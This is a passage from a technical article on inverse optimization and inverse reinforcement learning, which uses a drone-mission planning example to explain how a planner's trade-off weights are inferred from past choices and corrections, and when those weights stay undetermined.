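Aswani, Shen and Siddiq gave the first statistical treatment of the problem and separated two kinds of consistency. *Risk consistency* means that, as records accumulate, the fitted weights predict about as accurately as the best weights in the model would. *Estimation consistency* means that the fitted weights approach the true ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the distance loss gives risk consistency if the feasible sets are bounded and have an interior, the score is strictly convex in the decisions, and the noise has finite variance. Estimation consistency needs extra assumptions that make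 the weights identifiable. The risk consistency theorem doesn't cover drone assignments with a linear score, because the score isn't strictly convex and the feasible sets have no interior.

Chan and colleagues add that the suboptimality loss lacks such properties, and a simple example shows how it can give a wrong estimate even with unlimited records. Suppose a planner's true exchange rate is 2 minutes per risk point. Every mission offers a chance to avoid one risk point by adding some number of minutes, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the planner picks the wrong plan at random one time in ten. Minimizing the number of misses gives r = 2. Minimizing total suboptimality gives r = 2.6, and more data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in that value. The error arises because avoiding the risk usually adds more than 2 minutes, so most of the planner's mistakes are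 choosing the safer plan when it takes too long. The loss counts a choice that adds 7 minutes too many seven times as heavily as one that adds 1 minute too many.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues list three reasons why recorded plans may not fit any candidate objective exactly: the true objective may not be among the candidates, the records may contain measurement errors, and the planner may settle for a plan that is good enough. For the last case, they propose a loss that ignores the first δ of suboptimality. In the drone example, a δ of 3.2 minutes is just enough to reconcile all three missions, at r = 2.8. An analyst who has independent reason to think that planners ignore differences of three or four minutes might accept that.

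Their main proposal is *distributionally robust* fitting. Instead of minimizing the average loss over the recorded missions, they minimize the worst average loss over all distributions of missions and plans close to the recorded one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one would have to shift the records to turn one distribution into the other. If the allowed distance is large enough to include the true distribution with high confidence, the worst-case value is an upper limit on the expected loss for future plans, with the same confidence. For linear objectives and the suboptimality loss, the problem remains convex. In their numerical tests, the method often predicted new decisions better than two earlier approaches. The guarantee limits the size of future misfits, but in the example above it could hold even with the wrong value of 2.6.

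### Learning one mission at a time

*Online inverse optimization* updates the weights as planners produce new plans, so there is no need to wait for a complete archive. For each new mission, the software proposes a plan using its current weights, then receives the planner's plan and adjusts the weights. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced this approach in 2017, and *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) is the full version of their work. The approach needs only a solver for the forward problem, so it also works for routes and bundled tasks.

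One of their two algorithms, online gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to how much the proposed plan and the planner's choice differ on that weight's feature. In this example, r starts at 2 and the step size is 0.2. In Mission 1, the software proposes the plan with 10 risk points and the planner chooses the one with 4, so r rises by 0.2 × 6 to 3.2. In Mission 2, the proposal matches the planner's choice, so r stays at 3.2. In Mission 3, the software proposes a plan with 6 risk points and the planner accepts one with 10, so r falls by 0.2 × 4 to 2.4. Their other algorithm, multiplicative weights, multiplies the weights instead of adding to them.

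Researchers judge these methods by their *regret*, which is how far the software's proposals fall short of the planner's plans in total, measured with the planner's true weights. The software never observes the regret because it never learns those weights. The 2017 methods keep the regret after T missions within a constant multiple of √T. This limit grows only tenfold when the number of missions grows a hundredfold, so the average shortfall per mission shrinks toward zero.

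Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, trace the improvements since then. Several groups reduced the growth of total regret with T from √T to ln T, and the best of these bounds is proportional to d ln T for d weights. One of these groups, Gollapudi and colleagues, also found a method whose total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the software runs, but that limit was exponential in d. Later methods lowered the limit to a multiple of d and then of √d, although the first to reach √d needed an impractical amount of computation. Gupta and colleagues reach √d with a deterministic, polynomial-time algorithm.

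No method can guarantee a result better than a multiple of √d, because each of the first d missions could test a weight that no earlier mission involved. The earlier missions would then be no help, and the software would have to guess each time.

The new algorithm keeps total regret below 13√d, on a scale where the weight vector and each plan's feature vector have length at most 1. For five weights, that is about 29. A single proposal can fall short by at most 2, so the software's lifetime regret is less than 15 of the worst possible proposals would produce. The bound holds as long as the planner's plan is never worse than the software's proposal under one fixed set of weights, even if it isn't the best plan available. The three missions can violate even this condition. In the run above, the software's proposals for Missions 1 and 3 differ from the planner's choices, and no single r ranks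 both choices at least as high as the proposals.

The same theorem also limits how far the final weights can be from the true ones. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero, which is at most R from the true weights, where R is the greatest length they could have. After any number of missions, the distance is guaranteed to be at most about 1.46R. So the theorem allows the software to end up further from the planner's weights than it began, even when its proposals have become nearly as good as the planner's. This can happen because an error in a weight that never affects a choice causes no regret.

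### How often will the next plan match?

A staff that fits its weights once, from an archive, may want to know how often they will fail on the next mission. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, answer this for planners who never err. They assume that the missions are independent draws from one distribution and that a single set of weights explains every choice. From T past missions and d weights, they show that with probability at least 1 − β the planner's choice will fall outside the model's set of best plans in at most a fraction

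(2/T)(d + ln(1/β))

of new missions. The proof treats each past mission as a random constraint on the weights. At most d of the constraints are needed to pin down the selected solution, and this limits how often a fresh mission can contradict it.

The study of the Dow Chemical plant had seven features and 70 plans. If the planners had been perfectly consistent, the formula would give an upper bound of 29% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound below 5% would take 400 plans.

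A match in this sense can mean little, because when the weights make many plans tie, the planner's choice is almost automatically among the "best." Fatemi and colleagues solve this problem with the incenter, whose margins rule out ties in the past missions. The same formula then limits how often the model's single best plan differs from the planner's. The incenter also had the fewest mismatches in their experiments on synthetic data. They prove that, in general, no method can improve on the d/T rate by more than a constant factor.

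These results guarantee that the software will usually choose as the planner would in missions drawn from the same mix, but not that it will infer the right exchange rate. In an archive made up of missions like 1 and 2, r = 3.4 and r = 4.9 match the planner's choices equally often, though a planner with the higher rate would spend almost 50% more time to avoid a risk point. A mission in which avoiding one risk point takes four minutes would separate the two rates, but the guarantee doesn't extend to such a mission if the archive's distribution never produces it. The guarantee also doesn't cover contradictory records, since Fatemi and colleagues leave noise to future work.

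### Learning to beat the planner

All the losses so far treat the planner's plan as the target. If the planner was tired or rushed, this pulls the weights toward excuses for bad plans. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, looks for weights whose best plan is at least as good as the planner's on every feature. For features that measure costs, the *outperformance suboptimality loss* is

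ℓ(w) = [lowest score among plans no worse than x̂ on any feature] − [lowest score among all plans].

The outperformance loss differs from the suboptimality loss only in its first term, which replaces the planner's own plan with the best plan that matches or beats it on every feature. In the mission where a planner chose 52 minutes and 11 points over 30 minutes and 10 points, the suboptimality loss is 22 + r, so minimizing it pushes r down even though the chosen plan is worse on both features. The outperformance loss is zero at every r, because the 30-minute plan is also the best one, so the wasted minutes no longer distort the weights.

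The new loss accounts for waste but can't resolve conflicting trade-offs, so it doesn't help with the three missions. In each mission, the rejected plan is better on one feature and worse on the other, so the only plan at least as good as the planner's on both features is the planner's own. The two losses are therefore identical, and the fit is again r = 3.33.

It is also harder to minimize, since it isn't convex. One of Kitaoka's algorithms repeatedly replaces each observed plan with the best plan that matches or beats it under the current weights, then refits the weights as if the planner had chosen those replacements. It can stop at a local minimum.

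Kitaoka compared the two losses in five experiments with three optimization methods each, and the outperformance loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The clearest gains came from packing problems in which he had made optimal solutions worse by lowering some of their components. With 20 weights and the simplest method, fitting with the outperformance loss produced weights whose solutions matched or beat every observed solution in 98% of trials, against 16% for the ordinary loss. With 100 weights, the figures were 76% and 0%. However, Kitaoka measured success by the property that the outperformance loss is designed to achieve, and did so on the same observations used for fitting.

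A plan that beats the planner's on every listed feature may be worse on an unlisted one. The extra 22 minutes, for example, could have been a detour around a village. Kitaoka also proves that for one class of whole-number problems, equal weights always reduce the outperformance loss to zero, so the method can produce plans as good as the planner's or better without learning anything about the planner's preferences.

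### Plans made step by step

Some plans are sequences of decisions, each of which changes the options for the next. A drone that turns east at the first waypoint faces different choices at the second. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function, the score to maximize at each step, from behaviour in such problems. If each step's score is a weighted sum of features, the whole route's score is the same weighted sum of the features' totals along the route. The losses above therefore still apply, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithms have to avoid listing them.

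*Maximum-margin planning* looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every other route by a margin that grows with the number of steps on which they differ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that this is a special case of their method, in which d counts the differing decisions and h is the length of the weight vector. Because the count is a sum over steps, an ordinary route planner can find the strongest competing route. The algorithm slightly lowers the cost of each step that departs from the demonstration, runs the planner, compares the features of the resulting route with those of the demonstrated one, and shifts the weights to favour the demonstration.

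*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, models the planner as choosing better routes more often without always choosing the best. The probability of route x is

P(x) = exp(−β × score(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all routes. A large β describes a planner who almost always picks the best route, and β = 0 one who picks at random. Among all distributions that reproduce the planner's average features, this one assumes the least about everything else, which is the meaning of "maximum entropy". The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable:

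1. Starting from the end of the mission, work backwards and calculate the contribution to Z of all routes onward from each position.
2. Use these values to calculate how likely the model is to take each step, and from that the average features of its routes.
3. Compare them with the average features of the demonstrations. If the model's routes carry more risk than the planner's, raise the weight of risk.
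4. Repeat until the averages match.

This approach is a softened version of the suboptimality loss. As β grows, the negative logarithm of P(x̂), divided by β, approaches the amount by which x̂ falls short of the best route. In the three missions, with β = 1 per minute, the most probable exchange rate is about 3.22, close to the 3.33 that minimizes total suboptimality. With β = 0.1, it is about 2.89. If the analyst also fits β and allows no negative weights, the best fit has a risk weight of zero and a β of about 0.009. The model then assigns each of the planner's three choices a probability between 45% and 54%, about the same as a coin toss.

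## How should a planner's correction change the weights?

Suppose the software uses r = 6 for the two drones. In Mission 2 it scores A north at 40 + 5 × 6 = 70 and A south at 25 + 8 × 6 = 73, so it proposes A north. The planner changes this to A south, which is evidence that 6 is too high. How far r should fall depends on what the planner meant by the change.

### Better than the proposal, or the best plan possible?

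On the weakest reading, the planner's plan is better than the proposal and nothing more. If x⁰ is the proposal, x̂ the corrected plan, and lower scores are better, this gives a single inequality:

w·f(x̂) ≤ w·f(x⁰).

The strongest reading of a correction is that the corrected plan is the best one possible. The plan must then satisfy the same inequalities as a demonstration, one for each permissible alternative.

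Mission 2 has only two plans, so both readings give 25 + 8r ≤ 40 + 5r, or r ≤ 5. The readings give different results once there is a third plan. Suppose drone A could also go south by a shorter route past a radar, for a mission of 20 minutes and 10 risk points. At r = 6 this plan scores 80, so the software still proposes A north. The weak reading leaves out the short route and gives r ≤ 5 again. The strong reading adds 25 + 8r ≤ 20 + 10r, or r ≥ 2.5. This lower bound is justified if the planner considered the short route and rejected it. If the planner never thought of it, r could just as well be 1.

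Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a method on the weak reading. In *coactive learning*, the software proposes something, the user returns something slightly better, and the software learns from the difference. Shivaswamy and Joachims call a correction *α-informative* if it achieves at least a fraction α of the largest improvement available. An α of 1 is the strong reading, and an α near 0 is little more than the weak one. The software does not need to know α, which affects only the guarantee on its regret.

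They also checked the weak reading against real behaviour. Sixteen students each answered ten questions with a search engine, and the researchers built a "corrected" ranking by moving the results that a student had clicked to the top. Five assessors ranked the results by relevance, and by their judgments the corrected ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicking on search results is very different from planning a mission, but the figures suggest that corrections can be reliable as comparisons without being optimal.

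For routes, neither the software nor the planner can usually find the best plan. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, therefore assume that an expert improves a proposal through a series of small edits, each of which raises the plan's value by at least κ. Each edit then gives one inequality, but that inequality can be false when one edit depends on another. For example, moving drone A from north to south makes the plan worse until the planner also moves drone B, because the northern site is left unsearched. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses the same problem in robotics by learning from connected corrections as a sequence.

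### The smallest change ends in a tie

Methods for handling corrections also commonly use the exact method's rule of choosing the weights nearest to the old ones. Shi and colleagues favor this rule because the existing weights already contain a good deal of expertise and past data, and because people's priorities tend to shift through small adjustments that add up.

In Mission 2 the nearest value to 6 that satisfies r ≤ 5 is 5. At r = 5 both plans score 65, the same kind of tie as in the exact method, so the update needs a margin. If the planner's plan must win by M minutes, then

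25 + 8r + M ≤ 40 + 5r,

so r can be at most 5 − M/3. With M = 1 the update stops at r = 4.67, where A south scores 62.3 and A north 63.3.

Goetschalckx and colleagues use a general version of this rule, the *passive-aggressive* update. Let Δ = f(x⁰) − f(x̂) be the difference in features between the proposal and the correction. The rule looks for the weights closest to the old ones, in straight-line distance, at which the corrected plan wins by exactly M. The answer is

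new w = w + [(M − w·Δ) / ‖Δ‖²] Δ.

Their algorithm starts from all-zero weights, so M only sets the overall scale. For the two drones, the weight of a minute is fixed at 1, so M is measured in minutes and someone has to choose its value.

### Robot teams that gather information

*Inverse submodular maximization*, the method of Shi and colleagues, takes the software's own solver into account when using a planner's correction to change the weights. The US Army's DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory, where co-author Ellen Novoseller works, funded part of the research.

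The forward problem is to choose one path per robot, as described earlier. Each information measure in the score is *submodular*, meaning a path adds less when other paths have already been chosen. For example, two robots that watch the same ground see little more than one. The problem is NP-hard, so the software uses a greedy algorithm. It picks the path with the largest gain, then the path for one of the remaining robots that adds most to those already chosen, and repeats the second step until every robot has a path.

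Suppose the greedy algorithm had picked the supervisor's suggested paths in the order s₁, s₂, s₃. Then at every step i, and for every other path s still available at that step,

w·g(s₁, …, sᵢ) ≥ w·g(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, s),

where g lists the information measures for a set of paths. These inequalities are linear in the weights, and there are fairly few of them. Three robots with 15 paths each give 44 + 29 + 14 = 87 inequalities, whereas comparing the suggestion with every other complete plan would give 3,374. The software then looks for the weights nearest to the old ones that satisfy them all.

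Supervisors suggest a set of paths without any order, since they do not reason the way the greedy algorithm does. The weights need to satisfy the inequalities for only one order, but seven robots already have 5,040 orders. A branch-and-bound search avoids trying them all:

1. Start with an empty order and try each suggested path in first place. For each, find the smallest change of weights that satisfies the inequalities so far.
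2. Extend the order that needs the smallest change, one path at a time, until it is complete. Its change is the best found so far.
3. Go back and try the other branches. Adding a path adds inequalities, so the required change can never shrink. Abandon a branch as soon as it needs a larger change than the best complete order, or has no solution.

Treating the suggestion as greedy output can change weights that were already right. Suppose there are 11 cells to search in the north and 9 in the south, all of equal weight. Drone A can search either all 11 northern cells or all 9 southern ones, and drone B can search only 10 of the northern cells. The greedy algorithm sends A north, because 11 is the largest gain, and B then adds nothing. A supervisor sends A south and B north, which covers 19 cells. This plan is better under the existing weights, so no weight was wrong. But the greedy algorithm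 will produce it only if it picks A's southern path first, which requires the 9 southern cells to be worth at least as much as the 11 northern ones. The update therefore makes a southern cell worth at least 22% more than a northern one, even though the supervisor was only correcting the solver's mistake.

Shi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, without human subjects. In one scenario, robots measure soil moisture and strength to reduce uncertainty at 40 points and test two hypotheses about the soil. The simulated scientist's priorities shift twice, a pattern taken from earlier studies of field scientists. After both updates, the robots' paths were close to those computed from the assumed true weights. In larger tests with four objectives, the method also produced paths much closer to the reference paths than those produced by ignoring the suggestions, adjusting the weights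 in small steps, or sampling weights at random. The branch-and-bound search matched the optimal answers of a standard integer-programming solver, which became impractical beyond seven robots.

The simulated suggestions came from randomly drawn "true" weights, so these tests show that the algorithm can quickly find weights that match the suggestions when such weights exist. They don't show whether any weights in the model would fit an actual supervisor's suggestions. Even a single suggestion may have no solution, and several suggestions may conflict. In those cases the researchers don't require an exact match. They look for compromises between a small change of weights, scores close to those of the suggestions, and few robots on paths that differ from the suggested ones. Suggestions in which supervisors have more confidence count for more.

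### Allocating robots under risk

Shi and Sukhatme (2024), in *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, use a similar approach to correct numbers that describe an attitude to risk. In their forward problem, robots capture targets that may damage them. The software pairs each robot with at most one target and each target with at most one robot. Each pairing has a reward, net of travel and expected repairs, and a probability p that the robot stays intact. The software maximizes the total reward while keeping the probability that all assigned robots stay intact at or above δ.

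People tend to distort probabilities, so the model replaces p with a perceived probability, using a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec:

perceived p = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

There is no distortion when α = β = 1. Taking logarithms turns the safety condition into a risk budget of −ln δ. Each chosen pairing uses β(−ln p)^α of this budget. The greedy solver repeatedly takes the pairing with the highest ratio of reward to risk budget used, and stops when the next one would exceed the budget.

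A human's allocation then implies two kinds of inequality. At each step, the chosen pairing, with reward R₁ and probability p₁, must have at least as high a ratio as any open alternative with reward R and probability p. The factor β cancels from this comparison, which therefore carries no evidence about it, and logarithms make the rest linear in α:

ln R₁ + α ln(−ln p) ≥ ln R + α ln(−ln p₁).

The whole allocation must also fit within the budget. This condition is not convex in α, β and δ together, so an ordinary convex solver can't handle it.

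The aim is again the smallest change, measured here as a weighted sum of the absolute changes in α, β and δ. Shi and Sukhatme nest one branch-and-bound search inside another. The outer search builds up the order of the pairings as before. For each order, the inner search divides the possible values of β and δ into boxes, calculates the smallest change possible within each box, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best solution so far. Each further round of division halves the upper bound on the error.

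In an illustration with ten robots and four targets, the software starts with α = 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.8. A bold suggestion changes these to 0.49, 0.36 and 0.75, so the software treats a 50% chance of staying intact as about 74%. A cautious suggestion changes α to 0.75 and leaves β and δ unchanged, so the software treats a 90% chance as about 83%.

This study also had no human subjects. The researchers generated "pseudo-human suggestions" at random and used only cases that had a solution. With eight robots and eight targets, the answers were close to optimal once the inner search was eight levels deep, and the method used less than a megabyte of memory. A brute-force search took between five and ten minutes.

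### Small steps instead of full agreement

Both multi-robot methods require the new weights to reproduce the latest correction exactly. Coactive learning only moves them in its direction. The basic rule of Shivaswamy and Joachims, the *preference perceptron*, adds the difference in features between the two plans to the weights. For features that measure costs, as in the drone example, this is

new w = w + f(x⁰) − f(x̂).

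This rule is the gradient step from online inverse optimization, with the planner's improved plan in place of an optimal one. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives it from the slope of a loss that grows with the misfit. The slope depends on how much the plans' features differ, not on how wrong the weights were, so a step can be too short or too long. The table applies both kinds of rule to the correction in Mission 2, with the weight of a minute held at 1.

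| Update from r = 6 | New r | A north scores | A south scores | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 5 | 65 | 65 | tie |
| Smallest change, one-minute margin | 4.67 | 63.3 | 62.3 | A south |
| Perceptron, step size 0.2 | 5.4 | 67 | 68.2 | A north |
| Perceptron, step size 1 | 3 | 55 | 49 | A south |

A short step makes the planner repeat the correction, but it helps when corrections are unreliable. Goetschalckx and colleagues compared the rules with simulated experts in four domains, including routes for four salespeople who together visit 40 points. In some runs they created noise by giving the expert a feature that was hidden from the software. The passive-aggressive rules generally did worst, probably because a rule that fully corrects the latest error also fully adopts any mistake in the correction. When there was noise, the best rule in most domains was a perceptron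 that takes larger steps after corrections with more edits. Its steps were sometimes too large after the first few proposals, which needed the most edits, and limiting the number of edits per proposal helped.

I would expect the multi-robot methods to share this weakness, because they too insist on exact agreement with each suggestion.

A push on a robot arm can also be a correction. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), an arm carries a cup along a planned path, and a person who wants the cup lower pushes it down. The push happens at one moment, so the software first spreads it smoothly along the path to estimate the whole path the person intended. It then shifts the weights by the difference in features between the intended and the planned path, multiplied by a step size. This is the same update as the preference perceptron's, but the researchers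 derive it as an approximation to the most probable weights given all the pushes so far.

People's corrections usually change more than they intend. Someone who pulls the cup toward the table may also pull it toward their own body, and the software then learns that closeness to the body is desirable. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In simulations, a clumsy person had to make corrections at an average of 5.24 time steps under the rule that updates every weight, and 3.56 under the restricted rule. The same problem arises when a planner swaps two drones to save time, because the swap also changes fuel use, whether or not the planner considered it. But the restricted rule could also discard useful evidence, such as the three extra risk points that the planner accepted as a trade-off in Mission 2.

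In one study, ten people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm by pushing it. They used less effort and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it yielded and then returned to its old path. However, the experimenters chose the objective and showed participants the desired motion. The study is evidence that people can convey a known objective by pushing, which is easier than revealing a preference that nobody has stated.

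### Accepted plans and anchoring

Most proposals may need no correction, but a planner who accepts one does not necessarily agree with it. The perceptron and passive-aggressive rules do not change the weights when the expert accepts a plan. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptance as stronger evidence. It repairs planning models from a record of users' overrides, and it counts a model as explaining an accepted plan only if the plan is optimal or nearly optimal under that model. It also assumes that users override a proposal only when another plan is strictly better.

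If the planner had left A north in place in Mission 2, this treatment would imply r ≥ 5, give or take the tolerance. But a busy planner with r = 2 who clicks "accept" without reading the plan produces the same record as a careful planner with r = 6. The error also reinforces itself, because software that uses r = 6 proposes only plans that are best at r = 6. Every unread acceptance then fits that value perfectly, and a hundred of them would look like overwhelming support for it.

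Planners who do read the plan may still not think a change is worth the trouble. If r = 4, switching to A south would improve the score by 3 minutes. A planner who bothers only with gains of 4 minutes or more would accept the proposal anyway, so their acceptance implies only that r is above 3.67.

Something similar happened in the search-engine study, where the students clicked only on the top result or on nothing for roughly a quarter of the queries, so the corrected ranking was identical to the original. Shivaswamy and Joachims note that software can easily detect such cases and leave them out. Planning software could similarly record whether anyone opened the plan and for how long. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) makes a related proposal for robots, using the moment a person steps in as evidence of that person's goal.

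*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a value already seen. A planner who anchors on the proposal moves it in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose drone A can avoid a radar by a detour of d minutes, which leaves a risk of (10 − d)²/20 points. The best detour for a given r is then 10 − 10/r minutes. The planner's true r is 5, so the best detour is 8 minutes, but the software uses r = 1.25 and proposes 2 minutes. The planner corrects this only halfway, to 5 minutes.

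On the strong reading, a detour of 5 minutes is optimal only if r = 2, so the software adopts a value far below the true one. The weak reading requires only that 5 minutes be better than 2, which gives r ≥ 1.54, a bound the true value satisfies. Repeated corrections help to some extent. With r = 2 the software next proposes 5 minutes, the planner again moves halfway to the optimum, to 6.5, and the strong reading gives r = 2.86. But at 6.5 minutes the planner can improve the score by only about half a minute more. A planner who ignores gains below one minute will accept every such proposal, and the software's estimate will stay at 2.86.

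The model of Losey and colleagues includes a force of this kind by assuming that people choose a correction that improves the path but stays close to the original, because pushing takes effort. Their approximate update has no effort term, so the software doesn't account for corrections that stop short. The search-engine study suggests a way to measure how strongly mission planners anchor on a proposal. About a third of the students unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order, and their clicks still gave accurate comparisons. A staff could show planners a deliberately poor proposal during an exercise and compare their final plans with plans that others made from scratch.

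### New information, or a missing rule

In the earlier case of a fresh radar report, suppose the planner in Mission 2 agrees with r = 6 but has just heard that a radar in the south is off the air. That lowers the risk of A south from 8 points to 7 and its score from 73 to 67, which is now better than the 70 for A north because lower scores win. Software that still uses 8 points will cut r to 5 or below, and in later missions it will reject detours that this planner would have wanted.

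The motivating case in Shi and Sukhatme is an example. After several captures without damage, a supervisor concludes that the formula for p is too pessimistic and suggests smaller robots. The supervisor has changed a belief about the odds, but the method changes α, β and δ and leaves p as it is. If engineers later correct the formula with real damage data, the software will account for the lower risk twice, once in the weights and again in p.

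A correction can also point to a rule that the model lacks. Bouscary and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes motors, worth 2 each in the model, and machines, worth 5 each. Every machine needs a motor, but the model doesn't include this rule. Within its capacity limits, the software proposes three machines and no motors, and the user changes this to two of each. Raising the value of a motor from 2 to 3 is enough to make the user's plan optimal. But if handling capacity then falls from four items to three, the software again proposes three machines and no motors with the new weights, whereas it would propose two motors and one machine if the missing rule were added.

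Their system uses a large language model to suggest rules that would make sense in the situation, and optimization to check them against the overrides. It recovered a model equivalent to the true one in 78.9% of 38 test scenarios, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) more directly asks users to criticize a proposal, so that they can name features the software lacks.

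The easiest precaution may be to let drone planners edit the risk figures as well as the plan. The software can then solve the mission again with the new figures and the old weights. If it proposes the planner's plan, the correction gives no reason to change r.

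## When do the choices leave the weights undetermined?

Even when the risk figures are right and the planner never makes a mistake, many weights may fit the same choices. We leave Mission 3 aside for now because it conflicts with Mission 1. Missions 1 and 2 only require r to lie between 3.33 and 5 minutes per risk point, and every value in that range explains both choices perfectly.

Weights are *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine them up to scale. The ambiguity in scale is harmless, and fixing the weight of a minute at 1 removes it. Other ambiguities remain, some of them no matter how much data the analyst collects.

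### Repeating the same mission

Collecting more records of the same kind may not determine r. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which one person faces the same problem repeatedly, such as an operator who dispatches the same fleet over the same network every day. The score is linear, and the permissible plans form a bounded region with flat sides. If the true costs come from a continuous probability distribution, the best plan is almost surely a single corner of that region, because two corners can tie only if the costs balance exactly, which has probability zero.

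The costs are left undetermined when the best plan is unique. If one corner is better than all the others by some margin, it stays optimal under any small enough change to the costs. The costs that keep a corner optimal therefore form a full-dimensional cone, which geometers call the *normal cone* (apart from a change of sign). The cone depends only on the corner, so seeing the same plan again cannot shrink it. A hundred repetitions of Mission 1 would still give only r ≥ 3.33.

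Repetition does help when the records of the plan are noisy. Ahmadi and colleagues fit one optimal plan to all the observations and report the whole cone of costs compatible with it. With K observations and noise of typical size σ, the expected distance between the fitted plan and the true one is at most 2σ/√K, so 100 times as many records cut this bound to a tenth. Fitting took a median of 8 milliseconds with 50 variables and 10,000 observations, while the standard mixed-integer formulation, which fits a separate optimal plan to each observation, reached its time limit at 100 observations.

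Their theorem assigns each decision its own cost. Sharing a few weights across all legs narrows the set, but r still has no upper bound in Mission 1, which involves only two weights. As an exception, the choices can determine r exactly if the analyst forbids negative weights. Suppose a planner accepts 10 risk points when an equally fast plan with 4 was available. This choice requires r ≤ 0, so r must be 0. However, a missing feature is a more likely explanation than a planner who doesn't care about risk.

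### Features that the records cannot separate

Suppose the score also includes fuel, and every drone in the archive burns 2 litres a minute. If a minute has weight w and a litre has weight v, each minute of flight adds w + 2v to the score. A weight of 1 per minute and 0 per litre fits the archive exactly as well as 0 per minute and 0.5 per litre. The two sets of weights give different scores once the staff buys a drone that takes 10 minutes longer over a mission but burns 30 litres less. Using the new drone raises the score by 10 under the first set and lowers it by 15 under the second.

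To find such features, an analyst can build a matrix with a row for each rejected plan and a column for each feature. Each entry is the difference between the rejected plan and the chosen one on that feature. If one column is a weighted sum of the others, the records do not determine separate weights for those features. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) shows a related result for quadratic planning problems whose best plan lies away from all the constraints. If the paper's matrix of features has *full column rank*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, one plan determines the weights once the scale is fixed.

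Drone assignments have no such guarantee. The rows for Missions 1 and 2, (−20, 6) and (15, −3), together have full column rank, but r can be anywhere from 3.33 to 5 because a choice between two discrete plans gives an inequality, not an equation.

Past missions may never have required some trade-offs. If all the plans available in each mission needed the same number of operators, the operator column contains only zeros and the weight of an operator could be anything. Two features can also vary without ever conflicting. If the slower plan was always the riskier one too, a sensible planner would choose the faster, safer plan at any positive exchange rate r, so even a large archive of such missions contains no information about r.

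### Constraints that hide a preference

Suppose an order on the day of Mission 1 had limited every plan to 5 risk points. Sending A north carries 10 points, so A south would have been the only plan allowed, and the analyst could have learned nothing about r from the planner's choice. An analyst who had not heard of the order would still infer r ≥ 3.33.

Constraints can also hide differences between whole objectives. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, infer several objectives from the decisions of many people who weigh them differently. They construct two problems with the same constraints but different pairs of objectives. In each problem, the best unconstrained plan moves along a curve as the weight shifts from one objective to the other. The first problem's curve extends further than the second's, but the extra part lies outside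 the permitted region, and for those weights the best permitted plan is always the same corner of the region. The two problems therefore have the same *efficient* plans, which are those where no objective can be improved without worsening another. Even someone who observed all of these plans could not tell which pair of objectives people had.

### Parameters that appear only in combination

In the risk-sensitive task allocation of Shi and Sukhatme, β, one of the two numbers that describe how a supervisor distorts probabilities, cancels from the greedy solver's ranking. It remains only in the safety condition, where the sum of β(−ln p)^α over the chosen pairings may not exceed −ln δ. Dividing by β gives

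sum of (−ln p)^α ≤ (−ln δ)/β.

So β and δ affect the allocation only through the ratio (−ln δ)/β. The ratio is the same, about 0.223, with β = 1 and δ = 0.8 as with β = 2 and δ = 0.64. These two settings produce identical allocations for every set of robots and targets, so no number of suggestions can distinguish them.

Different parameter values can produce the same choices, which matters to anyone who interprets the fitted values as psychology. In the illustration with ten robots, the bold suggestion led to α = 0.49, β = 0.36 and δ = 0.75, which tre\
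at a 50% chance of staying intact as about 74%. Keeping α at 0.49 and setting β to 1 and δ to about 0.45 gives the same allocations but treats a 50% chance as about 43%. The supervisor could therefore be an optimist with a strict safety standard or a pessimist with a lax one. The method's penalties on changes and its permitted ranges determine which description it returns.

The maximum-entropy model has a similar ambiguity, because its β multiplies the score. Doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

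### Rewards for routes

Inverse reinforcement learning often allows a separate reward for each step of a route, which creates further ambiguities. The best-known one is *potential shaping*. Let s be the drone's current state, a its action and s′ the next state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each later step counts less. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero if the mission ends there), the reward

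R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leads to the same best routes as R.

For example, take γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at an eastern waypoint and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at the waypoint earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 10, which is 9 when discounted to the time of arrival, so the two cancel. An analyst who looked only at the arrival bonus would conclude that the planner likes to visit the east. Arrival and departure are another example of features that always move together, since a drone that arrives at a waypoint also leaves it. A model whose only features are time and risk generally cannot express such a bonus, which is a reason to use a short list of features if the list is right.

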